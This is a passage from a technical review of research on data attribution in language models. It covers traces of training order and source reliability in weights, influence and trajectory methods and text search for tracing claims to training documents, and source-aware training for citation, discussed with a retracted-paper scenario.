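A group's position on the line seems to reflect when the model last trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, as a seventh stage, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, which rules out the possibility that position reflects when the model first saw a group.

The amount of training matters too. Giving one stage 15 epochs instead of 5 pushed its group further towards the recent end. The researchers expect that a long stage followed by a very short one could appear in the wrong order, though they didn't test this. Recency alone also doesn't easily explain the mixed training result, because by the end the model had trained on all the groups equally recently and still kept some of the original order.

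Familiarity and confidence don't seem to explain all of this, although a model should be more confident about what it has seen recently or often. To test this, the researchers matched early and late examples on six statistics of the activations and, separately, seven statistics of the model's predictions. At most positions in the text, the probes still did about as well as probes trained on an equally small random sample. Measures based on the model's longer answers reduced accuracy by several percentage points but couldn't account for the whole effect. It remains unclear what the line measures, so it would be unwise to read a position on it as a date.

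The most discouraging result for tracing sources comes from a separate test in which every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. For example, a model might learn a person's date of birth in the first stage and occupation in the second. Probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and that signal vanished after mixed training.

The lasting trace therefore seems to reflect when the model encountered a person, not when it read a particular statement about them. Papers A and B are about the same drug, so if this result carries over, the weights would hold a much clearer trace of recent training on the drug than of which paper came first.

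All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the data were artificial. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, reached about 85% accuracy with a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and adds a small set of new weights. Nobody has shown whether much larger models keep a stronger or weaker trace.

### Traces of order in pretrained models

Related evidence comes from models that nobody trained specially for the purpose. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to help a developer prove that someone else's model derives from hers. The method relies on models giving slightly higher probability to text they saw later in training.

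They tested this on Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers have published the training data and its order. They measured the probability each model gave to passages from its training set and compared it with the passages' positions in the training order. The correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation this small is almost no use for judging any single passage, because some texts are much easier to predict than others.

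With enough passages, though, even a tiny correlation can be distinguished from chance. The researchers used up to a million passages per model. With a million passages, if a model's probabilities were unrelated to the order, the measured correlation would typically be within about 0.001 of zero. A correlation of 0.01 would therefore be about ten times larger than chance normally produces.

The trace also survived a lot of further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of the first pass through the data in an OLMo model that had since trained on another 544 billion tokens. They also tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, and found very strong evidence of the original order in all but six. The test also seems to have exposed a mistake in the documentation of one Pythia model, whose probabilities matched a different version of the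 training data from the one listed.

However, this test establishes provenance for a whole model and helps little with a single claim. It also requires an ordered list of the training passages, which most companies don't publish.

Developers also usually shuffle the documents within a stage of pretraining, so a model may train on a retraction notice before the retracted paper. Even a perfect memory of the training order wouldn't show which of two conflicting documents was the correction.

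A model can retain information about how recent its training data are overall without linking any particular claim to a date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tenses to estimate which year models treat as the present. If a model links one year with past-tense verbs and a later year with future-tense verbs, it implicitly places the present between them. Across 13 models, the estimated year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. It also shifted when developers changed the mix of data between stages of pretraining.

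### Whether a source was reliable

Source information can also affect a model less directly, because the model might learn more from a source in future if training on that source's text has helped it predict other text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports a small effect of this kind, from experiments first released in 2023. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and "implicit" means that nobody designed the training to produce it.

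They again used famous people with random strings in place of their names. This time, short definitions, such as "xyz Cleopatra", linked each string to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, so the tags had no meaning to the model before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions of strings, each marked with one of two tags, and on separate questions and answers about the same strings. One tag was reliable. If a definition with that tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra, for example that xyz was a queen. The other tag was unreliable, and the answers always contradicted its definitions.

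The second stage contained only definitions of new strings and people, with no questions to check them against. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others had the unreliable one. The researchers then asked the model about the new strings and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition.

The model answered more questions correctly about the strings whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions of the experiment. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so what it learned in the first stage must have changed how it learned in the second.

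The effect grew with model size and first became noticeable in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because larger models store more facts. To detect that a definition is unreliable, a model needs facts such as that Socrates didn't live in the UK. But the researchers also found a weak version of the effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles that required no such facts.

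One result doesn't fit the paper's title. The researchers also gave some second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on strings with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. A reader who trusted sources based on their record wouldn't learn more from an unknown source than from one that had always been right. The researchers say they can't explain the result. It didn't occur when they combined the two stages into one, so it may depend on how they divided the training.

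It is therefore safer to say that a source's record affected what the model learned than that the model trusted the source. The researchers' partial explanation doesn't involve trust. After the first stage, the weight changes from a definition with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the changes that would help the model answer questions about that string. Training on such a definition would therefore also improve the answers. The researchers don't know why the changes align.

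A source's general record can also outweigh the evidence about a particular statement. In another version, the reliable tag was right for 95% of its definitions, and the other tag was wrong for 95%. The model's answers reflected the reliable tag's few false definitions more than the unreliable tag's few true ones, even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. A retracted paper in a respected journal is a similar case, because the journal has a good record but the paper's claim has failed. Saying in plain words whether a statement is true may not reliably fix this, which matters for disclaimers in training documents. When the researchers used "is" and "is not" as the tags and trained only on the definitions, the model did better on the "is" definitions than on the "is not" ones when asked who someone was, but not when asked about facts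 such as the person's country.

The researchers also looked for the tags in the model's activations. They trained probes to predict, from the activations for a question about a string, which tag had introduced it. In the main version of the experiment, where the tag came first and the string second, the probes did no better than guessing. The tag had changed what the model learned, but the probes couldn't recover it. (A more powerful probe might still have found something.)

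The probes succeeded when the string came before the tag. The training objective may explain why. A model that reads the string first has to predict the tag from it, so learning which tag belongs to which string reduces its error. If the tag comes first, the model never has to predict it from the string.

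## Tracing a claim back to training documents

A model's weights contain traces of its training, but nobody can read a list of sources from them. Someone who still has the training documents can try to trace a claim back to them.

She could look for documents that state the claim, or for documents whose removal would change the model's answer. Papers A and B showed that a document can state a claim and have almost no influence on the model's answer. A web page that never mentions the drug could still affect the answer, for example by describing ten drugs with similar names that all lower blood pressure.

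After a retraction, a developer can use the documents that state a claim to check whether it still has support, and the influential documents to see what might change if the model were retrained without them.

### Estimating influence without retraining

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it. That takes one training run per document, which is out of the question for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training document z on a query q (here, a question together with the model's answer) is

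$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability, and θ* is the trained weights. The gradient, ∇L, has one number per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, has one number for every pair of weights and describes how the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights.

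The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient shows which way the document pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian turns this pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move, since the same pull moves them further where the loss is nearly flat. The query's gradient then shows how much this movement would affect the answer. A positive score means that removing the document should raise the loss on the answer, so the document helped to produce it. (Some papers reverse the sign because they consider giving the document more weight.)

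A model with a single weight, w, is small enough to check by hand. Each document has a value x, which is 1 if it states that the drug lowers blood pressure and 0 if it denies this, and the loss on a document is ½(w − x)². If three documents state the claim and one denies it, training gives w = 0.75. The gradient is −0.25 for each document that states the claim, 0.75 for the one that denies it, and −0.25 for the claim itself as the query. The Hessian is 1. The scores are therefore 0.0625 and −0.1875, and dividing by the number of documents predicts the effect of removing one:

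| Document removed | Predicted change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One that states the claim | +0.016 | +0.024 |
| The one that denies it | −0.047 | −0.031 |

The predictions have the right signs, but their sizes are only approximate because the formula assumes a tiny change in the training data, and this change removes a quarter of it.

Now suppose all four documents state the claim. Training gives w = 1, where every gradient is zero, so every document has an influence of zero. These scores are correct, since the model would learn the same thing from any three of the documents. But the model asserts the claim only because of the four documents together, so the zeros don't show that none of them taught it.

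### The approximations for large models

The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. This is usually false for neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues note that after the standard mathematical fixes, the formula no longer estimates the effect of removing a document and retraining.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries. TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids it altogether by asking how much each training step on a document reduced the loss on the query. As Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, one can estimate this by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products (their dot product). TracIn does this at several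 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and adds the results:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_k)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_k)$$

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network with a much simpler model built from its gradients, for which statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of leaving out an example. To test such methods, the researchers train models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by adding up the method's scores for the examples it trained on, and check whether the predictions rank the outputs correctly. On an image task and a language task, TRAK could match a method that requires thousands of retrained models, in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. The models were small, and most were trained on tasks that didn't involve facts.

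Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) designed TrackStar for a full pretraining dataset, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It processes the gradient of each passage as follows:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size during training, so that a few weights with unusually large gradients don't dominate.
2. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which replaces billions of entries with random combinations of them and roughly preserves which gradients are similar.
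3. Apply a rough substitute for the Hessian, estimated from the gradients of training passages and test questions. This reduces the effect of anything the questions share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
4. Scale the result to length 1, because long passages tend to have large gradients whether or not they are relevant.

TrackStar then processes the query in the same way and ranks passages by the dot product. In one comparison, scaling without the other corrections raised the share of questions for which a supporting sentence appeared in the top ten from 11% to 36%. Even with compression, the gradients of the 365 million training passages took up 87 terabytes.

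### Searching the text

Searching the training documents without examining the model takes much less computation. BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s, gives a document a higher score the more words it shares with the query, and counts rare words more heavily. A search for the drug's name and "blood pressure" would probably find papers A and B quickly. BM25 can't show whether a model learned anything from them, but it is a useful baseline because it doesn't use the model. If a method that examines the model can't find supporting documents better than BM25, its extra computation is wasted for that purpose.

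A stricter method is to look for exact matches. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that compares a model's response with the model's entire training data, several trillion tokens, while the user waits. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the system starts from each word of the response and finds the longest run of text that also appears in the training data, then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It shows the user the documents that contain the remaining matches, favouring long, distinctive matches.

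Matching output to training documents works best for memorised text, and small changes to the text can make it fail. In preliminary tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on snippets longer than 15. Matching could also miss a paper that reported A's result in new words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that matches also don't explain how a model combined several sources. For the derived claim Z, the system might find phrases from A, B and C, but it couldn't show that the model had combined them.

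### The first test of fact tracing

To test these methods, researchers need to know which documents taught a model a fact. Akyürek and colleagues found facts that a pretrained model, mT5, got wrong, fine-tuned it on sentences that stated them, and kept the facts it then got right. The fine-tuning sentences had presumably taught the model those facts.

Each method ranked a few hundred candidates, including all the supporting sentences. For each question, a method scored 1 if its top candidate supported the fact, ½ if the highest supporting candidate was second, ⅓ if it was third, and so on. The average of these scores over the questions is called the mean reciprocal rank.

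BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn scored 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from pretraining. The best combination of methods that used the model scored 0.68, although the researchers tuned these methods extensively and didn't tune BM25.

Oddly, TracIn did better with checkpoints from before the model was fine-tuned on the sentences. This is probably because mT5's earlier training included Wikipedia, so it could already partly predict many of the facts, even if it didn't give the right answer. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation. If the model already predicts a fact well, another sentence stating it produces almost no gradient, so a gradient method has little to detect.

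Another test therefore used invented facts about numbered entities whose names were written in several ways (such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity"), so that matching words would help less. TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Of TracIn's top ten candidates, 99.5% supported the fact, compared with 52% of BM25's. So gradients can identify the right documents when those documents are the only possible source. Published findings rarely meet that condition, because other papers, reviews and news stories repeat them.

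### The same test on a full training set

Searching only a few hundred candidates is also unrealistic. Chang and colleagues reproduced a TRAK score of 0.40 with 300 wrong candidates per question. When they used TRAK to search all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset, the score fell to 0.001.

For their main test, they pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens. They then searched all of it for passages behind 5,415 facts. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, averaged over the top ten passages for each fact. The comparison includes Gecko, a program that searches by similarity of meaning:

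| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Supporting passage in top ten | Change in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was much better at finding passages that change the prediction. (A second model judged which passages supported a fact, and human checks found that it was wrong a little over a tenth of the time.)

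The same split is starker in the test on the smaller set of sentences. Training on sentences that the dataset's imperfect automatic labels linked to the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on sentences retrieved by TrackStar raised it by 0.90%. Even a search that found exactly the labelled sentences would therefore have scored lower than TrackStar on influence.

But this measure favours TrackStar, because a dot product of gradients from the finished model is close to a direct prediction of the effect of one more training step. Adding a passage to a finished model is also different from never having trained on it. For a retraction, the effect of removal matters more. Chang and colleagues chose the extra step because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for each test would have taken too much compute.

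### Why influential passages don't state the fact

Many of the influential passages could help the model guess a fact without stating it. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the passage TrackStar ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. It doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it could strengthen an association between Ethiopian names and Ethiopia. For facts that appear moderately often in C4, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and about another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it.

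Other passages support the answer through an inference. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. This doesn't strictly imply that he spoke Dutch, but a person could reasonably infer it.

Saturation probably explains some of the gap too. The model learns very common facts early, so by the end of training the passages that state them have small gradients, and other passages can outrank them. Some results are noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about video games and comics.

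TrackStar found supporting passages more often as the models grew and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues infer that better models rely more on text that states a fact. If this trend continued, tracing would become more useful for larger models, but the largest model they tested is small by current standards and answered only 32.4% of the full set of questions correctly.

### Removing the evidence and training again

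Studies from 2026 test tracing more directly. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on a full dataset and the other on the same data without the sentences relevant to a fact. If only the first model learned the fact, those sentences must have mattered, and a good tracing method should find them.

In one of their factual tests, they trained a GPT-2 model on English Wikipedia. For each fact the model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. They then trained a new model on the remaining text.

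Filtering the training data lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts with enough coverage in Wikipedia. The full model had learned about 660 of these facts, and the filtered model failed to learn 261 of those, which suggests that it still learned around three in five. The filter could have missed some ways of writing a name, and because the test was multiple choice, the filtered model could have guessed some answers from general patterns. A developer who removed a retracted claim from her training data would face both problems.

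As a side effect, the filtered model got some facts right that the full model had got wrong, possibly because removing mentions of "Warsaw" made the model less likely to give that answer to questions about other capitals.

The researchers then traced the facts that only the full model had learned. They ranked sentences by how much more each one influenced the right answer than a wrong one. On average, the relevant sentences scored higher than the rest, but at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names, or 35% for a model trained on another dataset. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23". Scaling by length can move these up the list because a single name makes up most of the text.

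The models were small, and the researchers trained each only once, even though influence scores can vary between training runs. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, with up to 86% of the top ten correct, so a general failure of the methods doesn't explain the low scores for facts.

### When many documents repeat a claim

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how repeating a fact across documents affects tracing. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, and varied how many documents taught each fact. When N documents taught a fact, they counted how many of those documents appeared in a tracing method's top N results.

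TRAK found about 90% of the documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. Recall for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

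Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods score a document. Only a few words in it state the fact, but the methods average over all of them. The standard loss also gives little weight to words the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). A token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 therefore keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, even if it is the word that states the fact. This is the saturation problem at the level of single words.

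Gradient-based tracing finds more of the right documents when it uses the log-odds gradient and counts only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using the log-odds gradient raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

The improvement partly carried over to real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents from the benchmark that Akyürek's team built, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the largest number of documents, the new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. These are large gains, but the model still kept much of its accuracy. The experiments also used fine-tuning,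 where the relevant documents are much easier to isolate than in pretraining.

### Following a document through training

Trajectory-based methods avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum. They follow a document's effect through each later step:

$$\text{change in loss} \approx \eta_s\, \nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

The model trained on document z at step s and finished training at step T. The learning rate η<sub>t</sub> sets the size of step t, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Each factor in the square brackets describes how one later step changes the difference that the document made.

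The one-fact memory from the discussion of what weights keep shows why this helps. Training on A moved its answer by 0.5v, and B's step then halved any earlier difference, so A contributed 0.25v to the final 0.75v. Subtracting 0.25v leaves 0.5v, which is what training on B alone would give. Subtracting A's original change of 0.5v leaves 0.25v, which is wrong. In a real network the calculation is only approximate, because the later steps would have been different without A.

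Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the error in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They left one example out of one training step, replayed the rest of the training and compared the result with the estimate. They found that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, while most current models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared the two by rank correlation, where 1 means that the estimates put the examples in the right order and 0 means that they are no better than chance:

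| Model | Learning rate | Existing formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The corrected formula was better in every case, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the learning rate. In tests on small image classifiers, the error also grew with the number of training steps after the example, so the formula may be inaccurate for a paper that appeared early in a long pretraining run. Deng and colleagues tested no language model larger than 1 billion parameters, and they only trained existing models further, which is much shorter than pretraining from scratch.

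### Disagreements between the methods

The best method differed between studies. TrackStar did best in Sindlinger and colleagues' test on facts. In Yu and colleagues' test on invented functions, the standard version of TrackStar found less than 35% of the right documents, and EK-FAC did much better. BM25 also did well in Yu's test, but it did worse than the gradient methods in Sindlinger's.

At least part of the disagreement about BM25 comes from the scoring. Sindlinger and colleagues compared a right answer with a wrong one, such as "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany". The shared words cancel out, so BM25 can only match on "France". When they ranked sentences by the right answer alone, BM25 improved substantially.

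In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) advise against narrowing the search with a method that needs less compute and finishing it with one that needs more when the two rely on different kinds of information. They compared 12 methods on seven models and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, only the pairing of text search with similarity of meaning exceeded 65%. A developer who used BM25 to choose candidates for TrackStar could therefore discard the most influential documents before TrackStar scored them.

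### Using a trace after a retraction

Tracing gives someone handling a retraction a list of documents worth reading. If a journal retracts A, a text search of the training data could find B, along with press coverage of A and copies of its abstract. The reader could then check whether B reports new data. An influence method might add documents that affect the model's answer without stating the claim, although many of these would be irrelevant to whether the claim is true.

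After a retraction, she knows the document but has to find the claims that came from it. She could use the influence formula to compare A's gradient with the gradients of many possible claims, but she would have to write those claims down first, and could easily miss a derived claim like Z. The evaluations above all start from a claim, so they don't measure how well this would work.

No trace guarantees that removing a document will change what the model asserts. One reason, as Park and colleagues point out, is that most methods give each document a single score and treat a group's influence as the sum of its members' scores. Suppose a model asserts Z if it has trained on C and on at least one of A and B. Removing only A or only B has no effect, so both should score zero. Removing both makes the model stop asserting Z, but their scores still add up to zero. A list of influence scores, like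 a plain list of sources in a database, therefore can't represent "A or B".

Few people can run these methods at all, because they need different kinds of access:

| Method | Training data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, OLMoTrace | Yes | Only its answer |
| TRAK, TrackStar | Yes | Trained weights |
| TracIn | Yes | Weights from several checkpoints |
| AdamW formula | Yes | Weights and a detailed record of training |

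Companies that build commercial models could run the full range of methods, but they generally keep their training data private. Outsiders can run all of these methods only on models whose training data is public, such as OLMo, and not on models that release only their weights. A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot could search the web for a claim, but this would find documents that the model may never have trained on. Otherwise the hospital would have to rely on the model to name its sources, which ordinary training doesn't teach models to do.

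## Training a model to name its sources

A developer can try to teach a model to name its sources by putting source labels into the training text. Khalifa and colleagues call this source-aware training. They tested it on invented facts so they would know which document each fact came from.

### Source-aware training

The researchers generated biographies of fictional people and mixed facts from two to four biographies into each document. They produced 100,000 documents with about four facts each, and no fact appeared in more than one document. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames of the people in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

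The method starts from an existing model, here TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters:

1. Continue pretraining on all the documents, with the identifiers included in the text.
2. Fine-tune the model on questions about half of the documents, with responses that give the answer and then the identifier. This kind of fine-tuning, on requests and good responses, is called instruction tuning.
3. Test the model on questions about the other half. It has trained on these documents, but has never seen a question about them.

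Without the split, a model could pass by memorising which identifier goes with which question. During the test, a program also restricts citations to identifiers that exist in the training data.

When the identifier came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. When its answer was right, it cited the right document 47.3% of the time. The surname in a question reveals part of the identifier, but each surname appears in roughly 500 documents, so guessing from the surname would nearly always fail. With random eight-digit identifiers, the model still cited the right document 39.8% of the time.

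Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of the document, worked badly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model then links the identifier to the whole document rather than to the facts in it. A single identifier at the end worked reasonably well when they trained the model to recite the rest of the document between its answer and the citation, but this makes every response longer.

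The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying a fact into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. This is a problem for published research, where a finding usually recurs in other papers and seldom in reordered copies of the same paper.

The training made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose even when the biographies had no identifiers, because the biographies are unlike normal prose. It rose most when an identifier followed every sentence. That version, which scored 47.3%, also increased the amount of training text by about 80%. The version with recitation gave the best balance between citation and perplexity.

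### Moving to real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, plus invented documents written after the models' original training data ended. They used titles as identifiers and renamed documents that shared a title. Their main models were versions of Qwen-2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

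Repeating the identifier after each fact had worked on the biographies, but it barely worked on questions about scientific papers, where only 2.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were right. The biographies state every fact in a fixed template, whereas a question about a real paper may require the model to paraphrase a result or combine several passages.

Their solution, active indexing, uses language models to write extra training text in two directions:

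- Forward text goes from source to claim. A model picks out important names and concepts in a document, then writes questions that mention one of them together with the document's title. For paper A, a question might ask what that paper reports about the drug and blood pressure.
- Backward text goes from claim to source. A search program groups passages from two to four related documents. A model then writes a question that requires more than one of them, with an answer that names a title after each claim.

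Together these came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original corpus.

The benchmark has two sets of questions that need long answers and two that need short ones. The table gives the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations that were correct:

| Source of the questions | Answer length | Instruction tuning only | Title after each passage | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
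| Wikipedia | Long | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | Long | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | Short | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| New invented documents | Short | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

For long answers, another model judged whether the cited document supported the claim. For short answers, a citation counted as correct only if it matched the document the question was based on. This slightly understates accuracy because other documents sometimes support the answer too.

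Active indexing helped a lot, but most citations were still wrong. A model with 14 billion parameters trained this way reached 31% to 41% citation accuracy. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 23% on the Wikipedia questions and zero on those about web pages and scientific papers, although the researchers couldn't restrict it to valid titles.

A separate test on the invented documents suggests that simple labelling fails because a model can learn which title belongs to a document and still be unable to cite that document for a claim. When the title appeared only after each passage, extra passes through the data raised the share of documents that the model could name, given their full text, from 27.0% to 74.6%. But when the model had to name the document behind its own answer, its score fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing scored 95.2% and 54.2% on the same two tasks.

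The model does not seem to have relied only on guessing plausible titles. The right title ranked only 208th out of 6,822, on average, by similarity in meaning to the question and answer. In the group where similarity was least helpful, 40.0% of citations were still right, compared with 46.7% overall.

Quality fell even when the model was trained without titles, so most of the damage seems to come from further training on a narrow set of documents. After training on the invented documents alone, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.7 to 32.2 without titles, 54.3 with a title after each passage and 26.5 with active indexing. Accuracy on a trivia test fell from 56.0% to between 49% and 51% in all three cases.

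Nobody appears to have published a test of learned citation at the scale of real pretraining. The corpus of 390 million tokens is about 400 times smaller than C4, which the TrackStar tests searched, and developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens. Citation was still improving when the generated text reached 16 times the size of the corpus. That is encouraging for accuracy, but generating that much text for a full training set would be very expensive.

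### Building sources into the network

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, change the network instead of teaching it to write citations. Just before an ordinary model predicts a token, it holds a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Their model, PRISM, compares this list with a bank of learned lists called prototypes, and keeps the few that match best. The scores for the next token are then

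$$\ell = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

Each p<sub>i</sub> is a prototype, and a<sub>i</sub> measures how well it matches. W turns lists into token scores, and r is what the prototypes don't capture. Training pulls each prototype towards similar passages in the data, so a developer can look up the text that prototype represents.

The prototypes' contributions add up, so removing one shows exactly how the scores change at that step. The largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, and training used up to 50 billion tokens, far more than in Cite Pretrain. Average accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of that of comparable ordinary models.

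However, a prototype represents a group of similar passages. Papers A and B would probably share a prototype with many other papers on blood pressure, so removing it after A's retraction would also weaken claims that nobody has withdrawn.

### Labelling documents with web addresses

Some developers already include source labels in pretraining for a different reason, to speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the model also works without labels.

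Labeling pretraining text with its source is meant to speed up learning. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses did as well on a set of standard tests as one trained on 100 billion without them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose pretraining text carried labels for content type, language, domain and source.

A source label at the start of a document helps the model predict the text that follows, but the model doesn't have to work out the source from a claim, which is what citation requires. Huang and colleagues note that such labels can steer a model's behaviour without enabling it to cite.

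Labels might still help a model distinguish good sources from bad ones, but there is little evidence for this. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no benefit from labelling documents with quality scores. *Beyond URLs* (2025) did find one when the scores were fine-grained, but it measured how quickly the model learned, and a model can learn faster without giving less weight to poor sources.

*MAPLE* (2026) tested whether web addresses in news data help a model choose between answers that are correct in different places. It found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the addresses in pretraining, and suggests that publication dates or source types could help in the same way. But because both answers were correct somewhere, the tests don't show that a model would prefer a true claim to a false one.

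Labels can also make a model worse at identifying what kind of text it is reading when it has seen only a little of it, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial grammars.

The best evidence that a source's record matters is still the experiment with reliable and unreliable tags by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers which source is reliable from how well each source's statements explain the other training data. But the effect shrank as the researchers increased the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update, and effectively disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. Performance also fell generally, so it is hard to say how much of the effect would remain with the large batches used in real pretraining.

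A model may come to believe a claim even when the training document explicitly warns that the claim is false. Slocum and colleagues added such warnings to training documents. The model could identify these documents as false when asked, but training on them still made it believe the claims. The warnings weakened that belief mainly for the most outlandish claims.

### What a correct citation shows

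Huang and colleagues argue that when a model trained with active indexing reproduces a document's identifier, this is evidence both that the document supports the claim and that the claim came from it. A reader can check whether the document supports the claim by reading it, but the reproduced identifier doesn't show that the claim came from that document.

Suppose a model learns from a hundred news stories that the drug lowers blood pressure. Its developer then continues pretraining it on paper A, with A's title attached. The model now gives the same answer and cites A. The citation is correct, but A may have contributed nothing to the answer. Khalifa and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because each of their facts appeared in only one document, so the model always learned a fact from the document linked to it.

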